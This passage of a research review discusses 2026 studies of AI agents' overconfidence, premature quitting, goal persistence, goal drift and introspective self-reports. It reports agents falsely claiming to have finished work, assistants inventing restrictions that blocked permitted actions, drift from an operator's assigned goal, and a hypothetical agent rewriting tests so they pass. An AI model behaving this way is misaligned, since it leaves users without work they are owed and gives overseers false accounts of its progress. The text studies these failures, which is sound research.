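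This seems to be because agents often change direction. One agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence sank from 70% to 55% as it tried one combination of clues after another, then rose to 85% when it found the right man. The 55% mostly reflected a line of search the agent was about to drop. A single number can't separate an agent's confidence in its current method from its confidence in reaching the goal, but deciding whether to change method or give up depends on that difference.

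Li and colleagues found better discrimination at the halfway point in command-line tasks, where early actions change files and agents switch direction less often. AUROCs for three models were between 0.66 and 0.78. Calibration on the research questions was poor throughout. Halfway through, the agents' confidence averaged 77%, while their success rate was 31%. At the end, their confidence still averaged 65%.

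Good discrimination was still enough to make retries worthwhile. When the harness restarted an agent whose final confidence was below 90% and told it that its previous answer was probably wrong, the agent got more answers right for a given number of steps than one that the harness made stop and reflect midway. The cutoff works for the same reason as with the confident agent in the example above, whose answer is more likely than usual to be wrong when it reports 85% confidence.

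It is unclear why final confidence worked so well here and so badly in Kaddour and colleagues' reviews. Perhaps a failed search leaves visible gaps, such as a clue that no candidate fits, while a wrong edit can look finished.

### Optimism during long research projects

Research projects give an agent more time to find out that its method is failing. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) built five such projects from recent machine-learning papers. It removed each paper's method but kept its data, its scoring program and its baselines, the older methods the paper tried to beat. The agent had to invent a method, run experiments and beat the best baseline. An agent using GPT-5 did so in one of 15 runs. Giving the best run on each project another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results, because the agent spent most of the extra time on retries.

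In one project, an agent tried to help a simulated robot learn faster by adding artificial examples to its past experience. When returns (the robot's scores) were near zero, the agent wrote that they "should improve substantially". Later it wrote that its system was "in strong state" when the average return was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline. The agent made each prediction after changing the code or starting a new job, with no test in between. When results were poor, the agents in these projects tended to blame the settings or too little training time rather than question the approach itself.

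But in this run the approach may have been sound. The researchers had given the agent a hint describing the central idea of the original paper, which had beaten the baseline. The program meant to generate the artificial examples never produced any, so the store for them was empty at every checkpoint. The agent therefore had reason to keep the idea. Its mistake was tuning the system without checking that its parts worked, much as the calendar agent might spend hours rewriting a function without checking that the calendar ever calls it.

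Another agent, Claude Opus 4.5 running in the Claude Code harness, noticed a sign of failure but misread it. A training job had crashed, and its log had stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and remarked that the time was stuck, but it decided that the computer was probably just delaying its output and kept waiting. A GPT-5 agent made the opposite mistake when it saw empty logs from three jobs, concluded that they had failed, and cancelled them after 52 minutes.

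Garikaparthi and colleagues found these episodes by reading the records of more than 35 runs. They say that milder overconfidence was common, but they don't count the cases, and an upbeat sentence in a log isn't a stated probability of success. The one successful run shows that optimism isn't inevitable. The agent kept track of its results, changed a few things at a time, recovered from errors, and beat both the baseline and the original paper's method.

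### Training confidence against the outcome

If agents are badly calibrated because their training never rewarded accurate estimates, developers could add that reward. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step a confidence that matches its chance of eventually completing the task, given everything so far. Earlier methods rewarded confidence that matched whether the current answer or step was right. That is a poor target for an agent, because many different steps can be reasonable and a reasonable step can still be part of an attempt that fails.

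When an attempt ends, Y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the standard version of the method adds this reward for each step:

1 − (c − Y)²

Under this rule, an agent gets the highest average reward by reporting the true probability of success. If that probability is 0.2, an agent that reports 0.2 gets an average reward of 0.84, while one that reports 0.9 gets 0.35. Nobody needs to know the true probability to calculate the reward, because the outcomes of many attempts reflect it on average.

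Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts at household tasks, text adventures and online shopping in three simulated environments. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 for text adventures and from 0.46 to 0.85 for shopping. The 10% of steps where the trained model was most confident were more than four times as likely as the average step to come from successful attempts.

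These gains could reflect task difficulty or elapsed time rather than insight into how an attempt is going. A model can score well by predicting failure on hard tasks and success on easy ones. Failed attempts also usually run longer, so a high step number alone suggests failure. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in the three environments, beating the trained model in two of them. After Hathidara statistically removed the influence of these two factors, the model still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it had learned something beyond them.

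To separate difficulty from insight, he then trained the model on its own live attempts at the household tasks, six per task. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward, without lowering the success rate. Much of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. AUROC over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

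Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and on that comparison the household agent didn't measurably improve. It had learned to recognise early which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at a task would fail. In the text adventures, the agent got better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared by the end of the episode. Hathidara also trained a 14-billion-parameter model and found a modest gain in the same direction, but didn't test the method on anything close to a frontier model.

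Training like this could help the calendar agent decide whether to accept a repair, or when to tell the owner that the repair is beyond its abilities. It would help less in choosing between a fourth edit and the database, because that choice depends on whether the current attempt is going worse than another one would.

### Resilience or its counterfeit

An overconfident agent and a resilient one can look alike, since both keep working when an onlooker would have given up. Morton and Paul call an agent epistemically resilient when it needs more evidence than an impartial observer would before losing confidence. An agent's confidence counts as this kind of resilience only if the agent registers the setback and can still stop.

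Commitment doesn't explain most of the overconfidence in these experiments. Gemini gave its 99% estimate before any attempt, when it had no setback to withstand. The assessors had no task of their own to persist in, so they were closer to Morton and Paul's impartial observer than to a committed agent, yet they were still far too optimistic. A small test on 25 repairs gives little sign that they favoured edits by their own model. Both models rated GPT's edits higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. The simplest explanation is that GPT's edits were better, as its higher success rate in the main experiment suggests.

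Models differ in how much they adjust their expectations after failing. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, a model received nine offers of programming work, one at a time, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. It could see its earlier results, and the researchers chose the jobs so that it could do half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and soon accepted only about half the offers, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so their mistakes came mainly from overestimating their chances. The stated estimates also strongly predicted the decisions, which suggests that they reflected beliefs the models acted on. This does not show whether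 models report their other internal states accurately.

A model can therefore learn from failure and decline further work, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, but turning down a new job is easier than abandoning one in progress. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models on repairs deliberately made impossible without outside help, for example from the owner. In nearly every run the agent collected enough evidence to show that it needed help, but in about a third of runs it carried on until its budget ran out. Adding a tool for requesting help reduced that share from 34.0% to 6.7%.

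This result could mean that the agents had understood the situation and lacked only an obvious way to stop. But the tool may also have been a hint, since an agent with a button for requesting help has reason to suspect that it might need help. Chen and colleagues judged when the evidence was sufficient, and an agent can have that evidence in its context without believing that the repair is impossible.

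In other tests, agents could also stop but did so unreliably. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.5, wrongly continued with 23.5% of tasks for which it lacked a necessary capability. *AgentAbstain* (2026) paired tasks that an agent should carry out with similar ones that it shouldn't. All 17 models handled fewer than 60% of the pairs correctly, and models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at abstaining.

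On this evidence, the confidence that keeps current agents going is mostly overconfidence that looks like resilience. Agents have it before their first failure, an uninvolved assessor shares it, and it often changes little after failure or changes in response to the wrong signs of failure. A more direct test would give the same record of failures to the agent that had taken on the calendar repair and to a fresh instance with no task, then ask both for the chance of success after each new failure. If the working agent is resilient, its estimate should stay above the other's for a while, then drop sharply after enough failures, and it should stop editing. If it is overconfident, both estimates should start too high, and the working agent's may never fall far enough to make it stop.

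## What agents do after setbacks

When a job goes badly, some agents carry on too long, but many stop with hours of their time left. Overconfidence can cause either. Agents tend to overestimate their chances of success, which may keep them going, but an agent that wrongly thinks its repair works has no reason to attempt another. Agents also sometimes drift to a goal nobody gave them, and sometimes recover by changing method.

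### Quitting early

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 engineering and research tasks. In each task, an agent starts with a program that works but performs poorly, and has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. The agent can test its changes any number of times, and a separate hidden test determines its score. Each model attempted each task three times.

Where the aim is to make a program faster, the score is

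s = ½ × log(b/m) / log(b/r)

Here b is the original running time, m is the running time after the agent's changes, and r is the running time of a human expert's solution. An agent scores 0 if the program runs no faster, 0.5 if it matches the expert, and at most 1. One task was to speed up a language model's attention mechanism on an ordinary processor. The original program took about 750 milliseconds and the expert's took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got the time down to 18 milliseconds, for a score of about 0.93.

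Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score across all the tasks (0.68), followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.50). GPT-5.4 (0.36) and Grok 4.20 (0.35) finished below several open-weight models. Xu and colleagues attribute these low scores mainly to stopping early. In the attention task, for example, Grok ran the test script once and stopped. Scores depended more on how persistently an agent tested and edited than on how good its first attempt was.

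This is a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way. A model that is good at finding improvements has more reason to continue than one that has run out of ideas. The benchmark also favours persistence by design. Xu and colleagues chose tasks that need many rounds of work, and under their formula each halving of the running time in the attention task adds about 0.17 to the score, however late the agent achieves it. Agents also get no credit for stopping with hours left.

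These tasks have no natural end point, which makes it hard to say when an agent has quit too soon. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks with a defined one. For example, an agent might have to find 50 items in a software project that fit a description, and it succeeds only when an external checker has confirmed 50 different valid ones. The paper calls it a false completion if the agent claims to have finished before then, and premature stopping if the agent ends the run or turns to the user before then without making that claim. Agents did both, and some claimed more items than the checker had accepted.

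Preventing agents from quitting can show how much of the failure comes from quitting. Cai and colleagues ran the same 36 search tasks with three kinds of controller, the part of the harness that determines what happens to each action the model proposes. A standard controller lets the agent end the run at any time. A gated controller keeps the run going until the checker has confirmed enough items. A tracking controller does the same, but also records what the agent has submitted, removes duplicates and moves repeated searches on to a new page of results. The table shows how often agents succeeded with each controller in two different pieces of agent software.

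| Model and agent software | Standard | Gated | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, native | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1, native | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4, native | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4, LangGraph | 16.7% | 22.2% | 77.8% |

The gate helped a little and the tracking helped far more, which suggests that giving up was not the main reason agents failed. With the gate in place, GPT-5.4 in LangGraph kept working but lost track of its progress, and 74% of its submissions were items it had already submitted. In the calendar case, such an agent would keep testing the same three users' calendars and never get to the rest.

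Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison with sets of up to 20 small jobs, such as correcting a record and having a program check it. Agents with the standard and gated controllers never completed a set. Those with a controller that tracked the remaining jobs completed between 25% and 50% of the sets. GPT-4.1 mini did best and GPT-5.4 worst, so the more capable model was not the more persistent one here. However, some of the persistence comes from the controller, which steers the agent back to unfinished jobs, much as the code in Arjmandi's experiment kept his agent to its plan.

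An agent doesn't always need such a specialised controller. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 72.2% of the search tasks with either of two general-purpose memory systems and no gate. Two commercial products, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, solved many tasks that required 50 items. They succeeded in only three of nine under each condition when the target was 100, and adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help.

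### Leaving a task unfinished

An agent working over several weeks may abandon a task without deciding to. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems as personal assistants in simulated households and workplaces for 60 days. Each of the eight simulations contained 24 problems, such as an insurer listing a premium as unpaid when the bank has a receipt for it. The assistant had to find the problems itself in the daily records, contact the right people, get permission where necessary and act before a deadline.

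The systems resolved between 23.6% (Grok 4.6) and 61.6% (GPT-6 Astra) of the problems in time. In almost half of the 2,096 failures, the system had found all the key facts before the deadline. In 35.5% of the failures for which Zhang and colleagues had saved the system's exact input, the key facts were still in its last input before the deadline. Grok correctly identified 289 problems in time but never took a suitable step to deal with 128 of them.

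Two cases show different ways of letting a task lapse. In the first, Gemini noticed that a food business had an inspection and a pickup scheduled at overlapping times. It tried to ask about this on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the people concerned were available again and the deadline was a week away, but Gemini never went back to ask. In the second, someone's request for a rent review was rejected on day 19 because the evidence didn't match the required procedure. Qwen guessed that a further record was missing, although the rejection included no request for one, and made a note to retry once that record arrived. On day 24 it reported that it was still waiting.

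Qwen may not have dropped its goal by Cohen and Levesque's definition. It was waiting because of a false belief it had recorded as fact, which resembles narrative lock-in. Gemini's case looks more like a lapse of commitment, because an intention to sort out the schedule should have made it look for another chance to ask. In the same Qwen run, the rules did require Qwen to wait for a daily limit to reset, and it tried again the next day.

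Zhang and colleagues classified the main problem in 1,936 of the failures. Missing or unconnected information accounted for 30.2%, failure to take or adjust an available action for 21.3%, and restrictions the assistant had invented for 18.9%. In another 21.3%, the record didn't show what had gone wrong. These labels involve judgement, although human reviewers checked every one. The mix varied a lot between systems. Invented restrictions were the main problem in 29.8% of Qwen's failures but only 2.4% of Astra's.

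### Drifting to another goal

An agent can keep working hard but drift from the goal it was given. Menon, Saebo and colleagues studied this in a simulated investment fund in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). The operator's standing instructions, given in the system prompt, are to maximise profit. The fund's stakeholders then send emails complaining about the environmental harm its investments cause. Profit and low emissions conflict in the simulation, so the agent can't serve both.

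They measure drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

where S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and T is the total budget. An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1.

Over 30 steps of such pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted. The newer models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) showed no drift beyond small fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then put the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted into each newer model's context and had that model continue for ten steps. Qwen and the non-reasoning version of Gemini drifted further from the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently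 returned to the assigned goal.

The effect was stronger when the instructions themselves called for a change of goal. The agent had to reduce emissions to a threshold and then switch to pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini carried out 32 steps of the emissions phase and the next ten steps, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps.

Some of this drift is less serious than it looks from the scores. After taking over, most models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks the fund already held. Suppose an agent has 100 to manage, and it invests 30 of new money correctly but leaves 70 in environmental stocks. Every purchase it makes serves the right goal, yet its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (30 − 70)/100, or 0.7. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because they explicitly instructed the agent to use its whole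 budget, including existing holdings. In the simpler takeover experiment, GPT-5-mini drifted noticeably only when they left this instruction out. So an agent that seems to have lost its goal may only have misunderstood how much of the old work it was supposed to undo.

The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents had instructions to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pressed them to go by medical need. Drift in this case meant favoring medical need, which many people would want the agent to do. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, and only Qwen kept a notable amount of drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but say that the models' own values may also have played a part.

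All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and in the takeover under pressure they all inherited the same run, so the results are weak evidence of how often newer agents inherit drift. But the situation is realistic, since some harnesses switch models after repeated failures. Suppose a weaker agent had stopped looking for the fault in the calendar program and begun rewriting the tests to make them pass. A stronger agent that took over could easily continue doing this, even if it might never have started by itself.

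### Persisting too long

To measure excessive persistence, researchers need a task in which they can calculate when it is best to give up. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) adapts one that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind per net. On each turn the player sees how many of each animal are on offer and takes one of the offers. Switching to a different animal empties the net. The offers change gradually, with occasional sudden jumps.

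In an invented example, a player has 8 crabs in a net that holds 20 animals. At 2 crabs a turn, filling the net takes six more turns. If the number of octopuses on offer then rises to 5 a turn, the player could throw away the crabs and fill the net with octopuses in four turns. A player who keeps collecting crabs because 8 are already in the net commits the sunk cost fallacy.

Molinaro and colleagues had each model play 40 times and compared the models with people. They estimated each player's persistence bias, which is how valuable switching has to be before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. An optimal player would score 0, and a positive score means staying too long.

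| Player | Persistence bias | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 held on to a failing goal for longer than people did, which left it with about two fewer nets, or 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more persistent. It changed animal in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each, so Molinaro and colleagues couldn't calculate a bias for it. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments to behave like people, gave up too easily.

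Gemini and Qwen had biases close to the human one, but they may have persisted for different reasons than people did. When Qwen switched, it picked a poor alternative more often than people did, so it filled fewer nets. Gemini may have seen the original data in training, since the psychologists had published it.

The main experiment in the same paper shows a model persisting without learning. The player tries to brew potions by putting ingredients in the right order, and chooses freely among six potions on each turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, although its recipes were right only 7% of the time. People repeated their choice 54% of the time and got 40% of their recipes right. Many of them worked through the possible recipes in order, which Claude almost never did. GPT-5 also repeated its choice 93% of the time, but it did so because it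 had usually found a recipe that worked.

Molinaro and colleagues then described the same puzzle in terms of acrobatic moves instead of potions. In this version, Claude succeeded 45% of the time and repeated its choice 96% of the time. It was about as likely to stay with a goal when it succeeded nearly half the time as when it almost never did. We would expect this from a retry rule, not from an agent that weighs its results. Claude's favourite potion was also always the first on the list, which suggests a habit too. List order can't explain its behaviour with the fishing nets, because they were listed in random order.

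An agent can also keep pursuing a goal after achieving it. Zhang and colleagues found 69 problems on which an assistant tried to repeat an operation it had already completed, 59 of them involving Gemini. In one case, Gemini carried out an approved action on day 6 and received confirmation on day 7, but tried to use the same approval again on days 7, 9 and 13. Gemini should have dropped the goal once it believed it had succeeded. Either it did not form that belief from the confirmation, or the belief did not affect its actions.

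Some agents in Xu and colleagues' tasks kept thinking until no time was left to act. On GPU programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro took fewer than ten actions in 9 of its 12 attempts before time ran out. It was still deliberating in these runs, although the low action counts could make it look as if it gave up early.

### Recovering by changing method

Claude Opus 4.6 used its results to improve the attention program, making 44 rounds of changes in about 40 minutes and measuring the running time as it went. Kimi K2.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 also beat the human expert's time, but stopped improving at between 50 and 80 milliseconds. Qwen 3.6 Plus discarded a better version than the one it submitted because it wrongly judged that the better version broke the rules.

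Agents recover reliably when someone tells them what to change. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, an office sometimes returned a request and named the field to correct and the kind of source it wanted. When there was still time to respond, the five systems that ran on the same software sent an acceptable correction in all 99 cases, 91 of which led to the intended outcome. They also followed up successfully in all 126 cases where a reply had resolved only part of the problem, and 109 of those led to the intended outcome.

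The assistants did much worse when they had to notice for themselves that another method was available. The simulations limited how many records an assistant could open, but a tool for comparing two records could still reveal their contents. In 35 of the 80 failures that Zhang and colleagues examined, the assistant lacked important facts at the deadline. The comparison tool would have supplied them in 15 of those 35. In five of those 15, the assistant had already used the tool this way on another problem but didn't do so where it was stuck.

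Finding the facts was sometimes the only obstacle. Zhang and colleagues restarted three of Gemini's failed runs from a saved point and gave it the result of one such comparison, without saying how to use it. In two of the runs, Gemini then solved the problem in all three attempts. Without that result, it had failed all three. The third run's outcomes were mostly too unclear to score. Three attempts per run are very few, but this suggests that an agent that seems to have given up may only have run out of ways to investigate the problem.

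Reminders had less effect. When Zhang and colleagues prompted assistants to consider following up, retrying or finding another approach, one of three attempts led to a suitable step in each of two cases. The assistant met the deadline in only one of those cases. In the other, it asked its question on day 22, the day of the deadline, but did not carry out the solution until day 27.

One good recovery is weak evidence that an agent will recover consistently. DeepSeek noticed the same conflict in a pension record in three runs. In two, it took a step to protect the user's record of service, but in the third it waited for another document and did nothing. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36 on Xu and colleagues' tasks, but would have scored 0.53 if only its best attempt at each task had counted. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long research projects, also found that agents didn't consistently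 reproduce their strongest behaviour.

### Which results need belief and commitment to explain them

Much of the difference between agents that stop and agents that continue comes from the harness. Xu and colleagues ran four models on 25 of their tasks with three harnesses. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in one harness and 0.64 in another, with the same weights. The second harness included instructions to keep improving the program and not to submit the first version that passed. Each attempt there cost about five times as much, $2.05 instead of $0.40. Kimi was mostly following instructions in those runs, though an observer who saw only them might have called it determined.

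GPT-5.4, by contrast, averaged 0.03 lower in the harness that encouraged persistence than in the standard one. It also did better than the other three models in the harness where Kimi did worst. Stopping early may therefore have hurt GPT-5.4's results less than its low ranking suggests, since encouragement to continue didn't improve them. *Beyond Final Scores* concludes that a harness mainly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable.

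When different models behave differently in the same harness, the cause must lie largely in their weights, and so in how developers trained them. The difference in behaviour doesn't show whether particular rewards are responsible. GPT-5.4, for example, may have earned the same reward for a quick answer that passed as for one it had improved over several hours. In that case, training would not have favoured continuing, but several other explanations would also fit its behaviour. To test the reward explanation, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare when they stop.

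Context plays a larger role in the drift experiments. In one, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. Nothing else in the context signaled the change. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit. But it also abandoned its assigned goal when it took over from a model that had drifted. Commitment to its original goal would explain only the first result, while a tendency to continue the behavior already in its context would explain both.

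Belief explains more of the behavior in an experiment that Zhang and colleagues ran on Qwen3-Max. They gave the model a note that wrongly said it must not contact the people involved in a problem. It was allowed to ask them questions, but did so in only 5 of 60 attempts. It asked in 8 of 60 when they reworded the note without changing its meaning, and in all 60 when they corrected it. The model responded to the note's meaning rather than its exact wording, roughly as one would expect if it believed that contact was forbidden. In 360 further trials where a real rule forbade contact, it never contacted anyone.

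Belief can still help explain the behaviour even though the note caused it, just as a passenger can miss her train because she believed a misprinted timetable. But any belief the model had may not have been firm. When Zhang and colleagues rearranged the records and told Qwen3-Max explicitly that a temporary wait was over, it started asking questions again even though the false note was still there. Friedman and Duede might say that the model had accepted the ban as a working assumption without believing it.

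Commitment is harder to find in these results because the model can read its goal throughout most of the experiments. The personal assistants are a better test because they find the problems themselves, and most start each day with a new conversation. Only their notes, the conditions they have chosen to watch for, and any feedback carry over. If such an assistant returns to a problem a week later, something it wrote earlier may well be part of the reason.

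Often, though, these notes did not function as intentions in Bratman's sense. Over the same set of simulations, Qwen used its tools 4,504 more times than Claude Fable 5.1, and 44% of the extra calls only reported a risk or set up something to watch. The two resolved almost the same number of problems, 206 and 208. An assistant that records a problem every few days but never acts on it is reminding itself of the problem without having settled on doing anything about it.

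GPT-6 Astra comes closest to completing its tasks. Zhang and colleagues selected 275 cases in which both Astra and DeepSeek had correctly understood the problem in time. Astra resolved 262 of them and DeepSeek 207, so better understanding is unlikely to explain much of the gap. A firmer commitment might explain it, but so might Astra's harness, because Astra ran in different software from the other five systems.

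## Whether self-reports track internal states

After its third failed repair, the coding agent in the calendar case might write, "I'm confident the next edit will fix this, and I will keep trying until it does." The first half of that sentence might come from an internal state that represents the agent's chances as good, or it might be a stock phrase from training that the agent would write after any edit. A stock phrase can still be true. A salesman who tells every customer that the coat suits them is right about some of them, but his customers learn nothing from it, because he would have said it anyway.

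A self-report is a model's statement about its own beliefs, plans, confidence or other internal states. It is accurate if it matches the state it describes, whether or not that state is reasonable. For example, agents tend to overestimate their chances of success, but an overconfident agent that says it is confident has described itself correctly.

### Two tests for introspection

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to say what separates a real self-description from a plausible one. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model shows introspective awareness of a state only if its description of that state meets four conditions:

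- The description must be accurate.
- It must be grounded, which means that it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
- The influence must be internal, and not pass through text the model has already written. An agent that rereads three of its own gloomy messages and concludes that it is losing confidence has only done what any reader could do.
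- The description must come from a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model registers the state as a state of its own before it puts it into words.

Lindsey explains the last condition with a thought experiment. Someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to write "love". The model naturally begins "I am thinking about", then writes "love" because of the stimulation. The report is true, but the model hadn't recognised what it was thinking about until it finished the sentence.

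Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed a rival test in 2025, based on privileged access. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the test requires a model's reports about itself to be more reliable than anything a third party could infer with the same amount of computation or less.

A report can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the coding agent reads a log full of failed tests, loses confidence, registers this and says so. The report meets all four of Lindsey's conditions. But if another model could read the same log and predict the agent's confidence just as well, the agent has no privileged access. In the thought experiment about love, the model's report is more accurate than any outsider's guess, because nobody who sees only the text could know which neurons someone was stimulating. But the report fails Lindsey's last condition.

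Which test matters depends on what one wants to know. The calendar's owner may only want to know whether she would learn more by asking the agent than by reading its log, in which case the test is privileged access. For someone who wants to know whether the agent's words express its belief or only sound like a belief, the test is grounding. Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a representation of one's own state, which is much like Lindsey's last condition.

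### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access. They asked a model how it would respond to a certain prompt, for example whether its answer would be an even or odd number, or what the second character would be. Then they gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with the prediction. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning, so it couldn't produce the answer first and inspect it.

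At first, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on kinds of prompt left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That gain could come from learning general facts about GPT-4o's habits, which another model could learn from the same examples. So Binder and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour with further training that contained no descriptions of the change, and its predictions about itself followed the new behaviour.

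Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, warn that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model just because the two learned from different data or have different biases. They studied knowledge of grammar, for which linguists have long relied on people's introspective judgements. A language model's knowledge of grammar shows in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and researchers can also ask it whether a sentence is acceptable. If its answers came from introspection, they should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, summarise the study as finding that similarity between models explained most of models' apparent advantage in reporting on themselves.

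The two findings are compatible. Binder and colleagues' models could predict their own behavior only after special training, which the coding agents people use normally haven't had. The findings also concern different topics, and models trained on similar text probably have much the same knowledge of grammar, so privileged access would add little there.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then whether that answer is even or odd. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access but deny that it involves any representation of the model's own states. This may not matter much for reports of belief. Some philosophers think that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, without examining their minds. If the owner asks the agent whether it believes the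 fault is in the time-zone function, and the agent answers by considering where the fault is, its answer can be a good guide to its belief.

Simulation is much less promising for a report such as "I will keep trying". To predict this way whether it will still be working after ten more failures, an agent would have to simulate hours of work. The models Binder and colleagues tested already struggled to predict features of a long output, such as a story.

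### Planting a thought

Behavioural studies can't show directly whether a report depends on an internal state. Lindsey used concept injection to create a state in a model and then check whether the model reported it. He found a pattern representing dust by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it detected one, and added the dust pattern to its activations as it replied. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model couldn't tell from it whether a thought had been injected.

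A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept correctly, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has just written "dust" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own words.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often produced rambling or garbled text. Models with only pretraining succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms, so posttraining seems important for this ability.

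Injection might have made the model more inclined to answer yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and it did not say yes more often. He also asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. Injection raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. The ability therefore seems to depend heavily on telling the model what to look for.

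These rates make the model's reports of an injection much more informative than its denials. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection and the model fails to report 80% of the injections. When the model reports nothing, the chance that there was an injection falls only from 50% to 44%. When it does report an injection, there almost certainly was one, although the false-alarm rate could still be 2% or 3%, since only 100 trials were run without a false alarm. By analogy, an owner might learn very little when an agent denies having doubts.

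Lindsey stresses that even when Claude correctly reports an injected thought, the rest of its reply may be invented. For example, Claude said that one injected thought stood out unnaturally, but the experiment could not confirm this.

### Detecting a state or detecting something odd

Singh and colleagues object that two explanations fit Lindsey's results equally well. Every trial was either normal or had an injection, so "my activations have been altered" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. To separate the explanations, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept. This pushes the model towards the concept without injecting anything into its activations.

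Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models because it requires access to the weights. Of the open models they tried, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B showed Lindsey's basic pattern of some detections and few false alarms. But both also often reported an injected thought in the gaslight trials. When a third possible answer was added, that the text had been manipulated, Llama did about as well as chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

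This shows that success in the original test doesn't establish that a model monitors its own states, but, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that models lack this ability. A person can know that she is anxious without knowing whether the cause is bad news or too much coffee, and a model might likewise detect a state but not its source. For the calendar agent, the source of a state matters less than its content, since the agent's confidence will nearly always come from text. The owner wants to know how confident the agent is, and a general sense that something is odd wouldn't tell her. In a 2026 paper, Lederman and Mahowald argue that models have only this general sense, because they can detect that an injection occurred without reliably identifying the injected concept.

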